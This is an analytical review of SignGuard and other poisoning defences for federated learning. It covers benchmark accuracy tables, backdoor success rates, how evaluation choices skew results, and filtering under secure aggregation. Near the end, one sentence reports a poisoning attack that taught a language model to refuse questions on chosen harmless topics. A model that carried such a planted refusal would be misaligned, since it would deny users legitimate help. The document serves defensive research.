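Researchers who propose a defence choose the attacks and settings used to test it, just as those who propose an attack choose the defences. A third group that builds a benchmark has less reason to favour either side. FLPoison, the benchmark in *SoK*, covers 15 attacks and 17 defences, including SignGuard. SignGuard did well in some of the benchmark's settings but worse than plain averaging in one.

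### SignGuard in FLPoison

The benchmark trains LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In one training scheme, each client sends a single gradient per round, as in SignGuard's own tests. In the other, each client trains for five local epochs and sends the change in its model. The data are either IID or split by a Dirichlet distribution, which gives each client its own random mix of classes. The benchmark sets the distribution's parameter α to 0.5, and smaller values would make the mixes more uneven.

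Eight of the attacks are untargeted: random vectors, sign-flipping, LIE, Min-Max, Min-Sum, the attack by Fang and colleagues, the inner-product attack and Mimic. In Mimic, all malicious clients copy the same honest client's update. The copies are identical to the original, so a filter has no basis for rejecting only the copies, and that client's data get too much weight.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over these eight attacks.

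| Data | Client sends | Plain mean | Median | DnC | SignGuard | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | One gradient | 71.2 | 91.9 | 95.1 | 72.2 | 95.4 |
| MNIST, non-IID | One gradient | 47.0 | 52.3 | 66.1 | 54.7 | 88.3 |
| MNIST, IID | Change after local training | 75.1 | 85.9 | 97.6 | 95.5 | 93.3 |
| MNIST, non-IID | Change after local training | 56.5 | 59.7 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 90.8 |
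| CIFAR-10, IID | One gradient | 57.4 | 71.4 | 75.2 | 71.8 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | One gradient | 51.1 | 61.0 | 52.3 | 44.5 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | Change after local training | 63.5 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | Change after local training | 56.8 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 70.8 |

FLTrust has clean data and the others don't. Among the defences without clean data in this table, DnC beat SignGuard in every setting.

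#### IID data

The CIFAR-10 row with IID data and one gradient per round is closest to the main tests by Xu and colleagues. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 74.7% over all defences, far below the 93% they reached, so the models were less well trained. SignGuard scored about three points below that average. It also beat Multi-Krum (67.1%) and Bulyan (64.5%), as it did in their tests.

Xu and colleagues found that DnC collapsed under LIE, but in FLPoison it did better than SignGuard. Attack strength probably explains part of the difference, because LIE, the attack that SignGuard was built to stop, had little effect in FLPoison. On IID CIFAR-10 with one gradient per round, it lowered the average accuracy over all defences only from 74.7% to 74.4%. *SoK* attributes this weak effect to the small values of z that the original formula gives. With 4 of 20 clients malicious, for example, the formula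 gives z ≈ 0.16, about half the value that Xu and colleagues set by hand.

On MNIST with the same scheme, SignGuard was only one point better than no defence. If a successful attack leaves 10% accuracy and a failed one leaves 97%, an average of 72% means slightly more than two of the eight attacks succeeded completely, or more succeeded in part. Attacks that reverse the honest direction are the most likely cause, since plain SignGuard is weak against them. FLPoison has three of these (sign-flipping, the inner-product attack and the attack by Fang and colleagues), while Xu and colleagues' eight attacks included one.

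That can't be the whole explanation, because the same three attacks are in the CIFAR-10 average, where SignGuard lost little. *SoK* reports SignGuard's results only as averages, so they don't show which attacks got through on MNIST. The benchmark's code may also matter, because *SoK* describes SignGuard's last step as a plain mean of the accepted updates, without the clipping in the published algorithm. If the code matches this description, a reversed gradient just under three times the median length would have nearly three times the influence that clipping would allow.

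#### Local training

Local training can make honest clients' updates diverge, but SignGuard did better with local training than without it in all four FLPoison comparisons, and it gained 28 points on non-IID CIFAR-10.

Part of the reason may be that taking several steps averages out noise within each client's update. In the running example, five steps on fresh batches multiply both the length of the mean part and the noise variance by five, so the ratio of noise variance to squared mean falls from 25 to 5. The average cosine between two honest updates then rises from 0.04 to about 0.17. The same averaging makes LIE harder to detect, since a malicious vector with z = 0.3 would have about 25% positive signs instead of 7%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because local training also gave the models more training overall.

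These results help explain a SignGuard failure in the tests with stronger attackers. Zhao and colleagues found that SignGuard's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 89.3% under Min-Max when clients trained locally for five passes. If Min-Max had reduced accuracy to 10% in FLPoison's IID test with local training, accuracy under the other seven attacks would have had to average 82% to give SignGuard's overall average of 73.4%. That is higher than any of SignGuard's averages on CIFAR-10. Local training alone therefore doesn't make SignGuard collapse under Min-Max. Random client selection, the number of attackers or a single failed run are more likely causes.

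#### Non-IID data

SignGuard's worst result was 44.5% accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 with one gradient per round, compared with 51.1% for plain averaging. The filter seems to have rejected honest clients whose data were unusual.

The results for FLPoison's seven other attacks support this reading. These are label flipping and six backdoor attacks, which are not meant to lower overall accuracy. In the same non-IID setting, accuracy under these attacks was between 45% and 52% for Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, DnC, FLAME and SignGuard, all of which discard whole updates. It was between 61% and 76% for the trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median and norm clipping (which shortens long updates), none of which excludes any client entirely. Plain averaging reached only 55%, but some of the attackers enlarge their updates, which distorts an average much more than a median.

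*SoK* adds that strict filters converge slowly on non-IID data and may need a lower learning rate. The benchmark used a lower rate for some of them. Slow training could explain some of the gap, but the result is much the same for an operator, because a filter that needs a lower learning rate on non-IID data also needs more rounds.

#### Backdoors

Xu and colleagues did not test SignGuard against backdoors, but FLPoison did. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, of the seven targeted attacks over both training schemes and both data splits.

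| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| SignGuard | 33.6 | 37.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| FLAME | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 18.8 | 46.3 |

SignGuard reduced the attacks' success rate considerably, although its analysis of signs gives no reason to expect this. Its length filter probably accounts for part of the reduction, because several of the attacks multiply the malicious update to give it more weight. On MNIST with one gradient per round, the success rate was 10.0% with IID data and 54.9% with non-IID data. Xu, Zhang and Hu's sign test in AlignIns also became less effective when clients' data differed.

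On these figures, an operator who wants the best accuracy without clean data would choose DnC over SignGuard. However, DnC took 735 times as long per round as plain averaging on MNIST with LeNet-5, while Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the median and the geometric median took 15 to 53 times as long. *SoK* also raised the share of malicious clients on MNIST from 10% to 48%, in a test that did not include SignGuard. Under untargeted attacks, DnC and FLTrust lost about one percentage point of accuracy, FLAME about 20 and Krum about 35.

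### How the choice of test changes the answer

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers that propose defences and identified six choices that can make a defence look better than it is. The table compares its counts with SignGuard's own tests.

| Choice | Share of the 50 papers | SignGuard's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only MNIST | About 30% | No, four datasets |
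| IID data | About 50% | Yes, in the main tests |
| One gradient per client per round | About 40% | Yes |
| No test with very many clients | 76% | Yes |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | No, but no adaptive attack |
| Only overall accuracy | 96% | Yes |

The first figure looks too high, since only six of the 50 papers (12%) in Khan and colleagues' own list used MNIST alone.

The other sign-based studies share some of these weaknesses. Bernstein and colleagues, like Park and Lee, used simple attacks and one gradient per round. Xu, Zhang and Hu avoided more of these weaknesses by testing AlignIns with local training, non-IID data and random client selection.

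Khan and colleagues class random vectors, label flipping, sign flipping and bit flipping as "simple" attacks, which they consider weak. But these attacks are not weak against every defence. In FLPoison, random vectors and sign flipping were among the three most damaging untargeted attacks on average, and in SignGuard's own tests, sign flipping harmed plain SignGuard more than LIE did. Evaluations should include strong attacks from the literature, but an attack that is weak against Krum may still be effective against a filter that counts signs.

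#### What the re-evaluations found

Khan and colleagues then re-tested three defences, none of them sign-based. When 20% of clients were malicious, the attack by Fang and colleagues lowered the accuracy of a model trained with the trimmed mean by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Someone who tested only on MNIST would conclude that the trimmed mean had stopped the attack.

Another of the three, FLDetector, predicts each client's update from its earlier ones and removes clients that deviate. It found every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the greater distance between honest updates on FEMNIST, which makes malicious ones harder to distinguish. A filter based on sign shares could have the same problem if the shares differ between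 writers.

The training scheme also affects how much damage an attack does. In an earlier study that trained on MNIST for 2,000 rounds with one gradient per client per round, the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used local training, reached 98% in 50 rounds, and lost only two points to the attack. They reason that faster training gives the attacker less time. SignGuard was tested with single gradients, which is a harder setting for a defence, so this choice didn't inflate its results. But the results provide little evidence about most large systems, where clients train locally to reduce communication.

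#### Two kinds of non-IID data

Xu and colleagues reported good results on non-IID data, but FLPoison reported poor results for the same training scheme. The way each study split the data may explain the difference.

Khan and colleagues compared the Dirichlet split with the one that Fang and colleagues used, where each group of clients gets extra examples of one class. Clients in the same group have data from the same distribution, so each client's data closely resembles that of the others in its group. All clients also get about the same number of examples, and nearly always some from every class. The Dirichlet split gives clients different amounts of data and often no examples of some classes, which Khan and colleagues consider closer to real federations.

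When training used the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST under the attack by Fang and colleagues, accuracy fell as the data became less even, from 84% to 75% with the grouped split and from 80% to 59% with the Dirichlet split. Without an attack, accuracy stayed between 84% and 89% with both splits, so the results for the two splits differed mainly under attack.

Xu and colleagues' tests use a common pool of examples, which, like the grouped split, guarantees that honest clients have something in common. Their result and FLPoison's can therefore both be right, but the Dirichlet result is safer for an operator to rely on when they don't know how the clients' data differ.

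#### Who loses when a filter rejects honest clients

Overall accuracy can hide the harm a filter does to unusual clients. On FEMNIST with the trimmed mean, the attack lowered the global model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most individual clients ended up below 66%.

Khan and colleagues made nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes rare by removing 90% of their training images. Without an attack, overall accuracy was 68%, but the average of the ten per-class accuracies was only 52%. Under attack, these figures were 48% and 27%. If SignGuard regularly dropped the few clients with examples of a rare class, the model would get much worse at that class, but overall accuracy would barely change, and none of SignGuard's published accuracy figures could show the problem.

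#### Recent tests

Researchers were still using the same laboratory conditions in 2026. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) proposes another defence that needs no clean data. The server compresses and decompresses each update, then summarises the effect in five numbers, including the reconstruction error and the compressed size. It gives less weight to clients whose numbers are far from those of the majority.

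In tests with IID data and 9 of 25 clients malicious, the defence had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the others. It may share a weakness with plain SignGuard. If the compressor treats positive and negative values alike, reversing an update changes none of the five numbers. The defence's final step, a weighted median, would then have to limit the damage.

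Most tests also use image classifiers, although federated learning is now commonly used to train language models. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) reports that AlignIns failed to detect an attack that taught a language model, during federated fine-tuning, to refuse questions about chosen harmless topics.

### Very many devices and few attackers

Most tests so far assume that at least 20% of clients are malicious. In a system that trains on phones, that could mean tens of thousands of compromised devices.

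Khan and colleagues tested this case with text from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The dataset has 342,477 users, each acting as a client, and the server picked 50 of them in each of 1,500 rounds. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack by Fang and colleagues seriously damaged plain averaging, but Khan and colleagues consider it impractical to control that many devices, about 60,000 by their count. They describe plain averaging as unaffected when fewer than 5% of clients are malicious, and they measured no effect below 2%.

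How far this result extends to other data is uncertain. According to Khan and colleagues, Shejwalkar and others found in 2022 that attacks on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase had some effect on plain averaging even when only 0.01% of clients were malicious. Both studies still support the view that attacks become much weaker when the share of malicious clients is realistic.

#### What a sign filter would do there

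LIE's formula gives a positive z only if at least 3 of 50 selected clients are malicious. With fewer, the attackers can't become the median while staying on their intended side of the honest mean. If 1% of a large population is malicious, a random group of 50 contains three or more attackers in only about 1% of rounds. The problem that motivated SignGuard therefore mostly disappears, although an attacker can still choose a larger z by hand.

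The filter still rejects honest clients when attackers are rare. If 1% of clients are malicious, a round of 50 clients has an average of 0.5 attackers and 49.5 honest clients. At the acceptance rates that Xu and colleagues measured under LIE and sign-flipping, the server would reject an average of 2.5 to 15 honest clients per round to remove at most 0.5 attackers. Those rates come from tests in which 20% of clients were attackers, so they may be better when there are fewer, but the filter would have to be far more accurate to be worth using.

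Even a small share of attackers is dangerous if they repeat the same push every round, as in PoisonedFL. Suppose the server takes the plain mean of 50 updates per round, and on average one attacker every two rounds pushes every coordinate by one standard deviation σ. Over 1,500 rounds, these pushes could add up to 15σ, compared with about 5.5σ of noise from honest updates. The attack in the Stack Overflow test chose a new direction each round, so the result may not hold for attackers who repeat the same push.

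#### Records of past behaviour

With so many clients, a server rarely has a history for any one client that it could check for persistent attacks. In the Stack Overflow simulation, the server made 75,000 client selections in total, so the average client took part 0.22 times, and only about 2% took part more than once. Khan and colleagues conclude that FLDetector is incompatible with systems like this.

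The same objection applies to FLAIR, FedDAB and SignSGD with Federated Defense, but not to sign-based methods that use only the current round, such as SignGuard.

#### When 20% is realistic

A large malicious share is plausible if an attacker can register fake clients, as in the PoisonedFL tests, which is much cheaper than taking over real phones. How realistic this is depends on how the operator checks new clients, for instance whether each one needs a verified device.

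The other situation is a small federation of organisations. If one of five hospitals is compromised, the malicious share is 20%. The server knows every participant and sees all of them in every round, so it can keep records. But the four honest hospitals probably have different kinds of patients, and a clustering step has only four honest points. Losing one honest hospital would remove a quarter of the model's honest data. Tests with 50 similar clients give little information about this case.

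### Filtering updates that the server cannot see

An update can reveal something about the data behind it, so many operators want to use secure aggregation. This rules out SignGuard unless they compute the filter on protected data. Otherwise, they have to give up either the filter or the privacy.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* lists several designs that take the last route:

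- BREA and ByzSecAgg run rules similar to Multi-Krum as a joint computation among several parties, none of whom sees the inputs.
- PRFL does the same for FLTrust.
- ShieldFL computes cosine similarities on encrypted updates.
- SEAR uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the server's operator can't look into.

None of these is a sign filter. SEAR's approach would be the easiest to adapt, because code inside the protected area works with ordinary numbers and could run SignGuard unchanged. The clients would then have to trust the hardware.

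In cryptographic computation, additions and multiplications add relatively little overhead. Comparisons add a lot, because the computation must take the same steps for all values to avoid revealing anything about them. Sorting and clustering need many comparisons, and floating-point numbers add further overhead.

This is bad for sign statistics, because reading a sign means comparing a number with zero. With 50 clients and a million-parameter model, SignGuard's 10% sample requires five million comparisons per round. The clustering afterwards involves only 50 points. A cosine test needs more multiplications but only one comparison per client, between the cosine and a threshold. Clients could instead submit their signs and prove that these match their updates, but this would only move the work to the clients.

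*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* avoids most comparisons in this way. Its server adds up all updates, computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and the sum, and excludes clients below a threshold. However, the protocol solves a different problem, because its cryptography proves to the clients that the server followed the rule, while the server still sees every update. The proofs hide which clients the server excluded and how many, so attackers get less feedback for adjusting their updates.

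Across the attacks tested, the average loss of accuracy was below 4%, and the server could create the proofs within minutes. At five minutes per round, proving 500 rounds would take almost 42 hours, which a group of hospitals might accept. But the test that takes less computation also loses the advantage of sign statistics, because a minimum cosine would exclude honest clients before it excluded a typical LIE attacker.
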